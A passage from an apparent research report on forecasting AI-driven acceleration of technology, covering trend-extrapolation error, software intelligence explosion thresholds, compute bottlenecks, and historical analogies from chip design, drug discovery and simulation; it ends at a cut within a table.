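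The formula assumes that each shock is independent of the one before, but in the real data a year of unusually fast progress tended to be followed by another. This pattern, called autocorrelation, makes forecasts worse in two ways. A run of unusually fast years in the record looks like a higher drift, and future shocks reinforce one another when they would otherwise partly cancel. Farmer and Lafond let a share θ of each year's shock carry over into the next and found that θ = 0.63 best matched the errors they observed. For long records and horizons, Lafond and colleagues correct for autocorrelation by multiplying the variance by (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²), which is about 1.9 when θ = 0.63.

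When Farmer and Lafond estimated θ from the individual series, though, the average was only about 0.25. The higher value may therefore be making up for other faults in the model, and they say they cannot tell whether the model is correctly specified.

The forecaster also has to estimate K from the same few changes, which may vary unusually little by chance. This raises the expected squared error, relative to the estimated K², by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 2 for five changes and about 1.1 for twenty. The table applies these corrections to a forecast five years ahead.

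| Assumptions | Expected squared error, 5 past changes | Expected squared error, 20 past changes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent shocks, K known | 10K² | 6.25K² |
| Autocorrelated shocks (θ = 0.63), K known | 16.3K² | 10.7K² |
| Autocorrelated shocks (θ = 0.63), K estimated | about 33K² | about 12K² |

The bottom row is an approximation, and a rough one for five changes. It still suggests that the simple formula greatly underestimates the error when the record is very short.

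Farmer and Lafond also forecast future solar panel prices. The price had been falling by about 10% a year, K was 0.15, and they had 33 yearly changes up to 2013. Their central forecast puts the 2030 price below a fifth of the 2013 price, but they gave about a 5% chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

### What a short AI record implies

METR's time-horizon series starts in 2019, so by late 2026 it contains about seven yearly changes. For a forecast three years ahead, the basic formula gives (3 + 9/7)K², or about 4.3K². More frequent measurement would not reduce this. If a forecaster divides the same seven years into 84 months, the horizon becomes 36 steps and each monthly shock has a twelfth of the yearly variance, so the result is still about 4.3K². Monthly data improve the estimate of K, but a better estimate of the drift requires a longer history.

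A forecaster who believes that the pace changed in 2024 may prefer to use only the changes since then. With three yearly changes, the variance rises to 6K², which is worth accepting if the pace really did change. The choice of period can change a forecast substantially. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR extrapolated past progress to forecast when AI could complete tasks that take humans 167 hours, or a month of work. Using only the 2024–2025 trend made the forecast date earlier, with half the probability falling in late 2026 and 2027. METR estimated the uncertainty by randomly altering its data 10,000 times. This method accounts for errors in measuring the past but not for future shocks, and METR warned that real forecasts would have larger errors.

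The size of the error depends on K, which is hard to estimate for AI. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies were also more volatile, with K averaging about 0.02 plus three-quarters of the improvement rate. DNA sequencing, the fastest in their collection, improved at a rate of 0.84 a year and had a K of 0.83, so a typical shock was about as large as a typical year's progress. A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows at a rate of about 1.2 a year, faster than any technology they studied. If it were as volatile as DNA sequencing, one standard deviation of error in a three-year forecast would be a factor of about 5.6 in either direction. AI progress may well be smoother, but seven yearly changes are too few to be confident of that.

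Several kinds of curve can also fit the same short record. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) proposed a model in which growth levels off, but could test it only on the data used to fit it, because there were too few results to hold any back. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places AI models on a common scale, found that the best ones gained 0.55 units a year, similar to the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A forecast made with the same method in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress.

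A few years of data are especially unreliable when progress comes in jumps. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, examined 1.74 million electronic components from two distributors' catalogues. For each capability, such as the clock speed of memory chips, they tracked the level that only the top 1% of new products reached. They counted a rise of more than about 26% between observations as a substantial advance. Among the 29 capabilities they studied most closely, 78% of episodes of substantial advance lasted a single observed year. In three-year periods that began with an advance, the first year supplied 79% of the total gain on average, although starting each period at a jump pushes that figure up. Three years of data could therefore contain one jump or none, which would give very different rates.

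M'Hamdi and Jeong added information about the mix of products and competition between manufacturers to forecasts of advances in 204 capabilities. These forecasts were no better than those based only on the past record of the leading products.

### Estimating rates from patents

Researchers have reliable long-run measurements for only a few dozen technologies, which account for less than 15% of US patents. Forecasting AI's effect on engineering in general requires starting rates for many others. Singh and colleagues estimated these rates from about five million US patents granted between 1976 and 2015. They sorted the patents into 1,757 domains by finding where the American and international classification systems overlap. Internal combustion engines, for example, form one domain of about 20,000 patents.

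Their estimates depend on how central patents are in the citation network. A patent is central if many chains of citations between other patents pass through it. A patent's age and field affect its centrality score, so they compared each score with those from randomly rearranged versions of the network. They then took 30 technologies with measured improvement rates, worked out how those rates varied with average centrality, and used that relationship to estimate a rate for every domain. On their 0-to-1 scale, a rise of 0.1 in average centrality multiplies the estimated rate by about 1.9.

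The average domain improves by about 19% a year, but more than 60% of domains improve by less than 12.5%. Only 201 domains improve faster than integrated circuits, which improve by 36.5% a year. The slowest domain, mechanical skin treatment, improves by 1.9% a year, and the fastest, software for managing networks, by 229%. The highest software estimates deserve caution because they extrapolate far beyond the directly measured rates, which range from 3.1% to 65% in *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (2018).

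These estimates work best as a starting point for a technology without good data on its past performance. The domain that covers modern batteries and fuel cells has an estimated improvement rate of 13.3% a year, so a forecaster who expects AI to double the pace of battery engineering is predicting roughly 27% a year. The estimates provide little evidence about whether that will happen, because the method treats each domain's rate as constant.

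Singh and colleagues found that the number of patents in a domain explains only about 2% of the variation in rates of improvement. This doesn't mean that extra research effort hardly matters, because the comparison is between different technologies, some of which are harder to improve than others. It doesn't show what would happen if one of them suddenly received much more effort.

### When the drift itself changes

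The error formula describes shocks around a constant drift. If AI speeds up research, the drift itself changes, which the formula doesn't account for. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, similarly criticizes trend extrapolation in general for assuming continuity, which leaves it unable to predict a breakthrough or a plateau. METR's 2025 paper gives the automation of AI research as a likely reason for its own trend to steepen.

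Several of the historical series in Farmer and Lafond's tests contain a change of trend, so the errors they observed allow for changes of that size and frequency. If AI causes a larger change than any in those series, the error estimates will be too small.

If the rate of improvement doubles just after someone makes a forecast, the forecast misses by μτ in addition to the usual noise. For solar panels, with a yearly improvement of 0.10 and a K of 0.15, the average path after a doubling would stay within two standard deviations of the original forecast for more than thirty years, so the acceleration could go unnoticed for decades. For transistors, whose costs fell at a rate of 0.50 a year with a K of 0.24, the average path would leave that range after about a year. Both calculations use θ = 0.63.

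A projection from historical data is most useful as a baseline, an estimate of how much progress would have happened at the old pace. The speedup is the gap between this baseline and actual progress, so any error in the baseline causes an error in the estimated speedup.

Wright's law lets a forecaster allow for a larger effort by putting it into the formula, but the forecast then becomes less certain. In Lafond and colleagues' version of the error formula, if past production grew steadily and future production grows c times as fast, the second term becomes c²τ²/m. With five past changes, a five-year horizon and a doubling of growth, the variance is 25K² instead of 10K². It rises because the forecast extends further along a line whose slope is uncertain. The slope may also change when AI supplies the new experience.

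The best reason to trust the old drift is that many technologies kept improving at roughly the same pace while the tools used to develop them changed enormously. *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (2017) fits a single rate of 7.1% a year to the power a piston engine delivered per dollar from 1896 to 1971. During that time, factories adopted electric motors and assembly lines, and engineers gained access to computers. Farmer and Lafond's forecasts improved as they used more years of history, which also suggests that drifts stayed fairly constant. If drifts had changed often, the older data would have made the forecasts worse.

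This argument puts some burden of proof on anyone who predicts a large acceleration. Historical rates already include the gains from new tools, so a forecaster who raises the rate to account for AI has to explain why AI will contribute more than earlier tools did, or else the forecast counts the usual gains from better tools twice.

The evidence that the pace of improvement was steady is limited. The piston-engine series has only 22 data points in 75 years, and the fitted line explains 79% of the variation, so improvement could have been faster or slower than the trend for long periods. Nagy and colleagues also cite research showing that information technology improved faster than exponentially over long periods, and suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over short ones. Even where the pace was steady, price data don't show how much research it took to sustain it.

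## The growing research effort behind steady progress

A quantity that grows at a constant percentage rate forms a straight line on a logarithmic chart, whether the same number of people sustained that growth or the industry had to keep adding more.

The chip industry has needed more and more researchers to keep chip density growing at a steady rate. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compares the growth of chip density with the number of researchers behind it. The paper estimates that number by dividing research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers, so that higher pay doesn't count as more research effort. Density kept up with Moore's law, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity, defined as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, has therefore fallen to about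 one-eighteenth of its earlier level. The paper also finds that it fell sharply in other industries, products and firms.

A chip researcher today still adds far more transistors to a chip than one in 1971 did, but the percentage gain per researcher has fallen, and the doubling time depends on that percentage. A forecaster who extends Moore's law therefore assumes that research effort will keep growing at about its old pace, roughly 7% a year.

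### The ideas production function

Economists relate effort to progress with an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995, known as the ideas production function. In the version in Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, with L for research effort, it is:

growth rate of A = θ × L^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of the technology and θ is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much faster progress becomes when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate, but λ is below 1 if they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how much harder the next percentage gain becomes as the technology advances.

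If A grows at a steady rate, the right-hand side must stay constant, so the rise in L^λ has to cancel the fall in A^(−β). Written as growth rates, that condition is λ × (growth of L) = β × (growth of A), which rearranges to:

r = λ/β = growth of A ÷ growth of L

This r is also the number of times performance doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort, because when growth is steady, cumulative effort eventually grows at the same rate as current effort. Chip density grew by about 35% a year and research effort by about 7%, so r was about 5.

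Even with an r of 5, steady progress requires growing effort. If λ is 1 and chip makers had frozen their research effort, the growth rate would have halved after about 14 years. A single jump in effort raises the growth rate only temporarily, because researchers reach the harder improvements sooner and growth gradually falls back to r times the growth rate of effort. A lasting acceleration requires effort to keep growing faster than before.

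The record of steady progress determines only the ratio of λ to β, which makes the effect of AI hard to forecast. If AI suddenly multiplied research effort by ten, progress would become ten times as fast with a λ of 1 but only about three times as fast with a λ of 0.5, and both values fit the chip data equally well.

### When AI supplies the labour

Now suppose AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to A. Replacing L with a multiple of A in the equation gives:

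growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, r is above 1, and every improvement raises the growth rate, so progress speeds up by itself. The growth rate stays constant if r is exactly 1 and falls as the technology advances if r is below 1. Researchers call the self-accelerating outcome a software intelligence explosion because better software alone drives it.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates this with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. The first two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. How long the next doubling takes depends on how many papers it requires.

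| Doubling | AI researchers at work | Papers needed (fading case) | Months taken (fading case) | Papers needed (explosive case) | Months taken (explosive case) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases. In the explosive case, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, and the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many would fit into eight months, which is impossible. Eth and Davidson expect r to fall towards zero as software approaches the physical limits of what fixed hardware can do, though they see no reason why those limits should be just above human ability.

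When λ is 1, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the previous one. With an r of 3, each takes only 63% as long. With an r of 0.7, each takes about 35% longer, so progress slows, but it can still be fast for a while. If the first doubling takes a month, software still becomes about 30 times better within a year.

Chips have had an r of about 5 for decades without progress accelerating explosively, because people did most of the research and better chips did not create more chip designers. The threshold of 1 matters only once the technology supplies its own research labour, and a forecaster has to assume that it does.

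The forecaster also has to assume that r stays the same when effort grows at an unprecedented speed. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that under full automation, even the current pace of efficiency gains would expand the AI workforce 100-fold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. Nobody has measured how much work is duplicated, or how quickly good ideas run out, when a workforce grows this fast.

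### Estimates of r

Epoch AI estimated r for several kinds of software, and Eth and Davidson added rougher figures for algorithms in general and for hardware.

| Technology | Central estimate of r | Measure of progress | Measure of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, a chess program | 0.83 | Playing strength, converted into computing time | Tests of proposed changes |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | Computing power needed for training | Number of publishing authors |
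| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | Data needed for training | Number of publishing authors |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | Speed of solving problems | Number of publishing authors |
| Logic-puzzle (SAT) solvers | 3.5 | Speed of solving problems | Number of publishing authors |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 | Median gain in efficiency | US programming jobs and computer science degrees |
| Computing hardware | about 7, or 5 for graphics chips | Computing power per dollar | Research spending |
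| Whole US economy | about 0.3 | Productivity | Research effort |

Stockfish has by far the best data, since its developers measure how much each accepted change improves the program's play. The standard error of 0.15 gives a 95% range for r of roughly 0.5 to 1.1, which spans the threshold. However, the measure of effort is unusual because it counts tests, which are closer to computer experiments than to hours of human thought.

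For each of the next four fields in the table, Epoch AI had only one data point, an average rate of improvement over several years, which it combined with a broad prior range for r. The central estimates were all above 1, but none significantly so. For computer vision, the 5th to 95th percentile range was 0.8 to 2.4.

The threshold of 1 also applies less directly to some of these fields. In the feedback loop, A has to be the number of AI researchers that a given set of chips can run, but the computer vision series measures the cost of training a model, and the reinforcement learning series measures how much data a model needs. Cheaper training can increase research labour, since developers can use the savings to train a more capable model, but the increase need not be proportional.

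Efficiency can also improve faster than capability. Running more copies of a model doesn't help with a task the model can't do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore calculates separate returns for efficiency and capability, and finds that the smaller one determines whether progress accelerates. An r estimated from efficiency alone is too high if capability has the smaller return.

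Eth and Davidson think the published figures are more likely to be too low than too high. They allow up to a factor of two for improvements after pretraining, and perhaps another factor of two for new abilities that efficiency measures don't capture. This raises their best guess for r to between 1 and 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because computing power grew during past software progress and they assume it stays fixed in their scenario. These adjustments are judgements, and they are as large as the differences between the measured fields.

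Newer estimates of r are still mostly above 1. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite work by Anson Ho of Epoch AI and Parker Whitfill, an economist now at METR, that gives central values of 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. Chan, Winter and colleagues calculate that progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else held research back. Eth and Davidson co-wrote the paper with Chan and Winter, so it is not an independent check on Forethought's view.

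### Labour and computing power grew together

All these estimates for AI share a more basic problem. Developers increased both their staff and their computing power while AI software improved, and either could have caused the improvement. Suppose that software efficiency, staff and computing power for experiments all triple every year. Dividing the growth of software efficiency by the growth of effort gives an r of 1, whether effort means staff, computing power or any mixture of the two. The historical record would be the same whether staff or computing power caused all the improvement, but adding a very large number of AI researchers would greatly speed up progress in the first case and change very little in the second.

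One solution is to take the weights from elsewhere. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, found that computing power doubled about every two years, but AI papers and patents only about every ten. They assumed that each input contributes in proportion to its share of income. Using the accounts of US research organisations, they gave computing power a weight of 0.2 and researchers 0.8. With those weights, doubling computing power alone raises output by only about 15%. Their model fits the long record fairly well, but results on AI benchmarks doubled every two and a half to three years, much faster than papers and patents. The weights also come from research organisations of all kinds, whereas AI developers spend far more on computing.

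The conditions for an intelligence explosion also depend on whether extra labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu derived these conditions in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). If labour and computing power are close substitutes, the threshold for r is still 1. In an intermediate case, where each input has a fixed weight, r multiplied by the weight of labour must exceed 1, so with a labour weight of two-thirds, r would have to be above 1.5. If the two are poor substitutes, an explosion can happen only if ideas become easier to find as the technology advances, and in that case human researchers alone would be enough to cause one. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure substitutability from changes in relative prices, but the results were inconclusive.

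Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, go further and leave labour out of their main model, making computing power for experiments the only input to the ideas production function. Adding AI researchers therefore has no effect on progress in the model, and they acknowledge that this rules out a software-only explosion by assumption. They chose this approach because they consider it plausible and it keeps the mathematics simple.

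In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If computing power for training and for experiments grows at the same rate, then:

growth of time horizon = s × (1 + r) × growth of computing power

The number s measures how strongly the horizon responds to training compute when the algorithms stay the same. Whitfill and colleagues estimated it from two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ mainly in size. They found an s of about 0.45, so doubling training compute lengthens the horizon by about 37%. OpenAI's computing power and time horizons grew at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025, so s × (1 + r) was about 1 and r was about 1.2. Even with r above 1, progress does not accelerate by itself in this model, because AI adds nothing to the input.

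Under the formula, slower growth in computing power leads directly to slower AI progress. Whitfill and colleagues applied it to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which the growth of computing power slows from about 2028. AI would then have an even chance of completing a month-long task in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Adding human researchers to the formula, but not AI researchers, changes the results little. With a labour weight of 0.67 and an r of 0.95, both estimated for OpenAI, halving the growth of computing power reduces the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

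The result therefore depends mostly on the assumption that computing power drives everything, and the evidence for that assumption is thin. The comparison of Llama and Qwen models supports a constant s, but the authors note that it doesn't distinguish their model from others with the same property. More recent data cast some doubt on the model. Anthropic reported in mid-2026 that the horizon's doubling time had fallen from seven months to four. In the model, that would require the growth rate of computing power to rise by three-quarters. Developers haven't published enough about their computing power to show whether it did. If it didn't, then better training methods, AI labour or something else outside the model must have contributed.

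A shortage of computing power could also limit progress if some algorithms are useful only at large scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that pretraining algorithms became 2.5 times as efficient each year at the largest scale, but only 1.5 times at small scale. In the extreme case, new algorithms would be worthless until developers bought more chips. But researchers may have concentrated on large-scale methods because they expected computing power to keep growing. With a fixed supply of chips, they might look for and find other kinds of improvement.

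### How much research a better model adds

Until AI can do all the research, L does not simply rise in proportion to A. A better model adds some amount of useful work to a process that still includes people, and Cunningham and colleagues built their model around that amount. They ask whether AI can make progress accelerate when staff and computing power stop growing, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. It requires three responses, each a percentage change in one quantity for a 1% change in another, to multiply to more than 1:

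(algorithmic efficiency to research effort) × (research effort to AI capability) × (AI capability to algorithmic efficiency) > 1

The first response, r, is 1, because algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year while staff and computing power for experiments have also roughly tripled. The third is 6.5 if capability is measured by the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so tripling efficiency adds about seven ECI points. For the product of the three responses to exceed 1, the second must exceed 1/6.5, which means each extra ECI point must add about 15% to research effort. At that threshold, the seven points gained in a year would be enough to triple research effort, which companies have so far done by paying for more staff and chips.

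Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when the evidence did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in output, which is about 9% per point, compounded. Meeting the threshold over the same period would have taken roughly a twelvefold gain. The calculation is generous in that it counts the full gain, although staff labour is only one part of research effort. But it may understate the current rate, because it averages over early models that helped little. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

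The conclusion that AI has not reached the threshold depends heavily on r. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate for pretraining alone, in which algorithms become three times as efficient each year. They also list an estimate of ten times a year for all stages of development. With the same growth in effort, the higher estimate raises r to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7% per point, which is below their 9%, so the available estimates allow either answer. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of effort also gives r only while progress is steady, so the method becomes less reliable when AI starts to change the pace.

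Some direct evidence suggests that AI labour runs into diminishing returns sooner than human labour. METR researchers had an AI agent try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. The agent found cheap improvements at first but had nearly stopped making progress after spending a few thousand dollars. Human contributors cost roughly $2,500 in labour for each 1% gain, but their returns fell much more slowly. The agent's results come from a single run on one narrow problem. If they hold more widely, a thousand AI researchers may add much less than the equation implies, because they would all find the same easy improvements.

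Whitfill and Cunningham, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They list many reasons why an acceleration might fade, but find none strong enough to rule out a long and rapid one. Whitfill also led the work on compute slowdowns, so the two models reflect different assumptions about what limits research more than the positions of rival camps.

AI companies could narrow the disagreement with data they already have. The most useful figures would show how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and AI labour, and how quickly each part is growing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an experiment that would be even more useful, in which companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power to separate the effects of two inputs that have always grown together. Because that would be expensive, they also propose that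 companies ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

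## Past hardware and engineering tools as analogies

AI companies have not published experiments that separate the effects of research labour and computing power, so forecasters also look at what happened when earlier tools took over part of engineers' work. To make a forecast, they choose a class of past cases, state which feature AI shares with them, take a rate of improvement or a delay from those cases, and adjust it for known differences.

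Suppose a forecaster wants to know how much AI will shorten the development of new batteries. Computer simulation seems comparable, because it also lets engineers reject bad designs without building them. If simulation cut development in another industry from three years to one, the starting estimate is a threefold speed-up. But batteries need ageing tests. If a three-year battery project includes six months of tests that can't be shortened, only the other 30 months shrink to 10, and the project takes 16 months, a 2.25-fold speed-up. A forecaster who thinks drug discovery is the better comparison might expect no speed-up at all, so the choice of comparison can matter more than any later adjustment.

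### Chip-design software

Engineers once drew chip circuits largely by hand. Since the 1980s, software has increasingly turned written descriptions of what a chip should do into circuits, arranged them on the silicon and checked the result. The industry calls this electronic design automation, and like AI, it automates skilled design work.

In the mid-1990s the chip industry worried that these tools were not improving fast enough. *Engines of Progress* (Spencer and Seitz, 1997) estimated that chip complexity was growing by about 60% a year and designer productivity by about 20%. If both rates had held, the design work needed for a new chip would have grown by a third each year (1.6 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.33), or about 18-fold over ten years. Spencer expected design costs, team size and design time to become major barriers to the industry's growth.

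The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), the industry's joint planning document, includes estimates of how much money better design tools saved. ITRS's *2001 Design* (2001) and *Design* (2003) compare the estimated cost of designing a chip for a handheld organiser with what it would have cost if design tools and methods had stopped improving in 1993.

| Year | Estimated design cost | Estimated cost with 1993 tools and methods | Ratio |
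|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | $15 million | $342 million | 23 |
| 2003 | $20 million | $630 million | 31 |

Design costs rose by a third in two years even though the tools were saving more than before. The larger figures come from a model, since nobody designed a 2003 chip with 1993 tools. A 31-fold saving over ten years is about 41% a year, whereas the other estimate, productivity growth of 20% a year, gives only a sixfold gain. The industry's own figures for the effect of its tools therefore differ by a factor of five for roughly the same period.

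Harry Foster, who has long reported on surveys of chip projects, argues in *Why the design productivity gap never happened* (2013) that the industry never felt the effects of the gap. Foster starts from a milder version of the warning, in which manufacturing capability grew by about 40% a year and design productivity by about 20%. At those rates, each chip would still need nearly five times as much design work after a decade. Semiconductor Engineering's *Productivity Keeping Pace With Complexity* reports that in a 2020 survey, designs had become larger and design times shorter while team sizes stayed essentially flat. Better tools contributed, but so did reuse. Engineers were building chips from more and larger predesigned blocks, so transistors per engineer could rise much faster than the amount of new design each engineer did.

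Reuse has not permanently solved the problem. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* reports that in the 2024 survey, only 14% of projects got a chip right on the first manufacturing attempt, compared with about 30% historically, and 75% ran late. Foster now refers to a "Productivity Gap 2.0".

A forecaster could use this history to predict either that AI tools will fall behind the growing difficulty of the work or that they will offset most of it, but it gives little reason to expect development time to fall dramatically. Companies used much of the extra productivity to design more complicated chips, much as car makers did with cars, and Nvidia still takes about two years between new architectures.

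### Drug discovery

Between 1950 and 2010, drug companies gained far more powerful tools but got fewer new drugs for their money. *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (Scannell et al., 2012) found that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950. In a later essay for the OECD, Scannell puts the total fall by 2010 at roughly a hundredfold. This trend is nicknamed "Eroom's law", from "Moore" spelled backwards, after Moore's law.

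The number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose about 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s. From the mid-1990s, the cost of testing a library of molecules against a protein fell about tenfold. DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster after the 1970s. A forecast of drug approvals based on improvements in these tools would have been wrong about both the direction and the size of the change.

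Scannell and colleagues proposed several causes. A new drug has to improve on every older one, and the older ones get cheaper as their patents expire. Regulators have become more cautious after each safety failure. Companies also tended to add staff and spending without much evidence that it helped. Their last explanation, the most relevant to AI, is that companies relied on screening huge numbers of molecules against a single biological target, though success in that test poorly predicts whether a molecule will help a patient.

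In *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016), Scannell and Jim Bosley modelled drug discovery as a search through many candidates with an imperfect test. They measured the test's quality by the correlation between its results and the candidates' effects in patients. A change of 0.1 in that correlation could outweigh a tenfold or even hundredfold change in the number of candidates a company screened. Faster screening therefore does little good if the test favours the wrong molecules.

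The tools may still have helped, because efficiency might have fallen even further without them. *Breaking Eroom's Law* (Ringel, Scannell and colleagues, 2020) found that output per dollar had begun to recover after about 2010, and gave some of the credit to better information about which biological targets matter, including evidence from human genetics. Sequencing may therefore have raised efficiency decades later by improving the choice of targets. A forecast based only on the years before 2010 would have missed the recovery.

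### Simulation in tyre and car development

Simulation software shortened the whole design cycle at the American tyre maker Goodyear. Developing a new tyre used to take about three years. Engineers drew up a concept, built prototypes, and tested them in the laboratory and on the road. A tread-wear test alone could take four to six months. From the early 1990s Goodyear worked with Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, on software that simulates how materials deform.

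For a decade the simulations only supplemented the prototypes. In 2003, when sales were falling and it needed a new all-season tyre quickly, Goodyear began simulating designs before building prototypes. Key design time fell from three years to less than one, according to the Council on Competitiveness' *Goodyear Puts the Rubber to the Road with High Performance Computing* (2009), and the share of the research and engineering budget spent on building and testing tyres fell from 40% to 15%. Engineers could also explore hundreds of designs at a time, up from a handful, according to the US Department of Energy (2021).

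Simulation had such a large effect because it replaced the slowest part of the work and predicted how real tyres behaved well enough for engineers to trust it. Screening in drug discovery did neither. The ten-year delay also matters, because anyone measuring the effect of simulation at Goodyear in 2002 would have found little change in the design cycle. The later gain required managers to reorganise the work around the tool.

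Goodyear is also a success story chosen as a case study, and companies that bought similar computers and saw no improvement seldom become case studies. The Council on Competitiveness promotes high-performance computing, Goodyear's own managers supplied the figures, and the 2003 project had unusual urgency and support from senior management. Accounts of the old cycle's length range from two to three years, so the speed-up may have been closer to twofold than threefold.

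The car industry offers a broader record and shows a smaller speed-up. *Shortening Lead Time through Early Problem Solving* (Fujimoto, 1997) names "front-loading", or finding design problems early, when they are cheap to fix, as a key reason why some Japanese makers cut engineering time from about 30 months to 20 or less in the mid-1990s. *Shortening Product Development Time Through 'Front-Loading' Problem-Solving* (Thomke and Fujimoto, 1998) connects this approach with computer modelling, simulation and rapid prototyping. Engineering became about 1.5 times faster, but this applied only to the later part of the project, since the time from first concept to launch hardly changed.

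### AI as a chip designer

AI already designs parts of chips, which gives forecasters a case closer to their subject. The best-known example is Google's AlphaChip, which places a chip's largest blocks, such as its memories, a task called macro placement. It learns by reinforcement learning, with a score for each finished layout. Google's researchers reported in *Nature* in 2021 that AlphaChip took less than six hours to produce layouts that matched or beat those human experts had spent months on. Google has since used it in several generations of its own AI chips.

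Other researchers disputed the result. Igor Markov's *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* argues that the *Nature* paper left out critical steps of the method and most of the inputs needed to reproduce it. A separate team had already tried to reproduce the method in 2023 and questioned its performance. AlphaChip's developers replied that this team had skipped pre-training, which lets the system learn from earlier chips. They said the team had also used a twentieth as many programs to collect experience and half as many processors, and had stopped training too soon.

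Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, tried to settle part of the dispute over AlphaChip. They tested its latest release against other tools, including a strengthened version of simulated annealing, a search method from the 1980s. They scored the layouts with commercial software that completes the wiring and reports the chip's power, speed and area. They list AlphaChip's ability to handle larger designs, and the method for pre-training it, as still unconfirmed. "Months to six hours" is a poor measure of AI's contribution for forecasting, because AlphaChip should be compared with the best conventional software given equal time and computing power.

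Later methods have a weakness similar to the one in drug discovery. Wang et al. (2025), in *Benchmarking End-to-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms*, ran six leading AI methods on 20 circuits, carried each design through to the end, and found the final power, speed and area unsatisfactory. *DiversePlace* (2026) gives a likely reason. Most of these systems learn to minimise a quick estimate of wire length, and engineers check the chip's timing and the feasibility of its wiring only afterwards, so a system can become very good at minimising the estimate without producing a much better chip.

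By 2026 AI agents had moved on from placing blocks to designing whole processors. *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) reports that one such processor, Frostbite, delivered 4.59 times the performance per watt of a simple conventional core in tests before manufacture. On the 15 workloads without AI tuning, the ratio was 3.83. These figures measure the quality of the design and are weak evidence of how much sooner a finished chip will reach customers.

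According to Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), a Chinese industry analysis, AI is cutting chip design cycles from 18 to 24 months to less than a year. Its main example is Jalapeño, a chip for running AI models, which OpenAI and Broadcom took to tape-out, when designers send the finished plans to the factory, in about nine months. Broadcom has designed AI chips for other companies for years and could reuse much of that work, so AI may deserve only part of the credit.

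Broader industry data show wide use of AI but no faster projects so far. Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026) surveyed 604 people about verification, which means checking that a design behaves as intended. Of these, 82.8% used AI beyond the trial stage, but only 9.0% said it was broadly integrated across their verification work. The survey counted older machine-learning methods as AI, so the first figure overstates the use of recent agents. Siemens EDA's companion *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) found that verification took about half of project time, most projects were behind schedule, and the share of chips that worked the first time had fallen again. Designs were also becoming more complicated, so AI may have helped, but not enough to offset the added complexity.

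### Design time and factory time

Better design software doesn't make a factory process silicon faster. In 2003 the ITRS described manufacturing times as a matter of weeks, with little uncertainty, and design and verification times as a matter of months or years, with much more uncertainty. Advanced chips now go through many more manufacturing steps. The Semiconductor Industry Association estimated in 2021 that making an advanced wafer takes 14 to 20 weeks, and that packaging and testing take about six more. The table assumes five months for each pass through the factory and excludes the time engineers need to diagnose a fault.

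| Design time | Total with one factory pass | Total with two factory passes |
|---|---|---|
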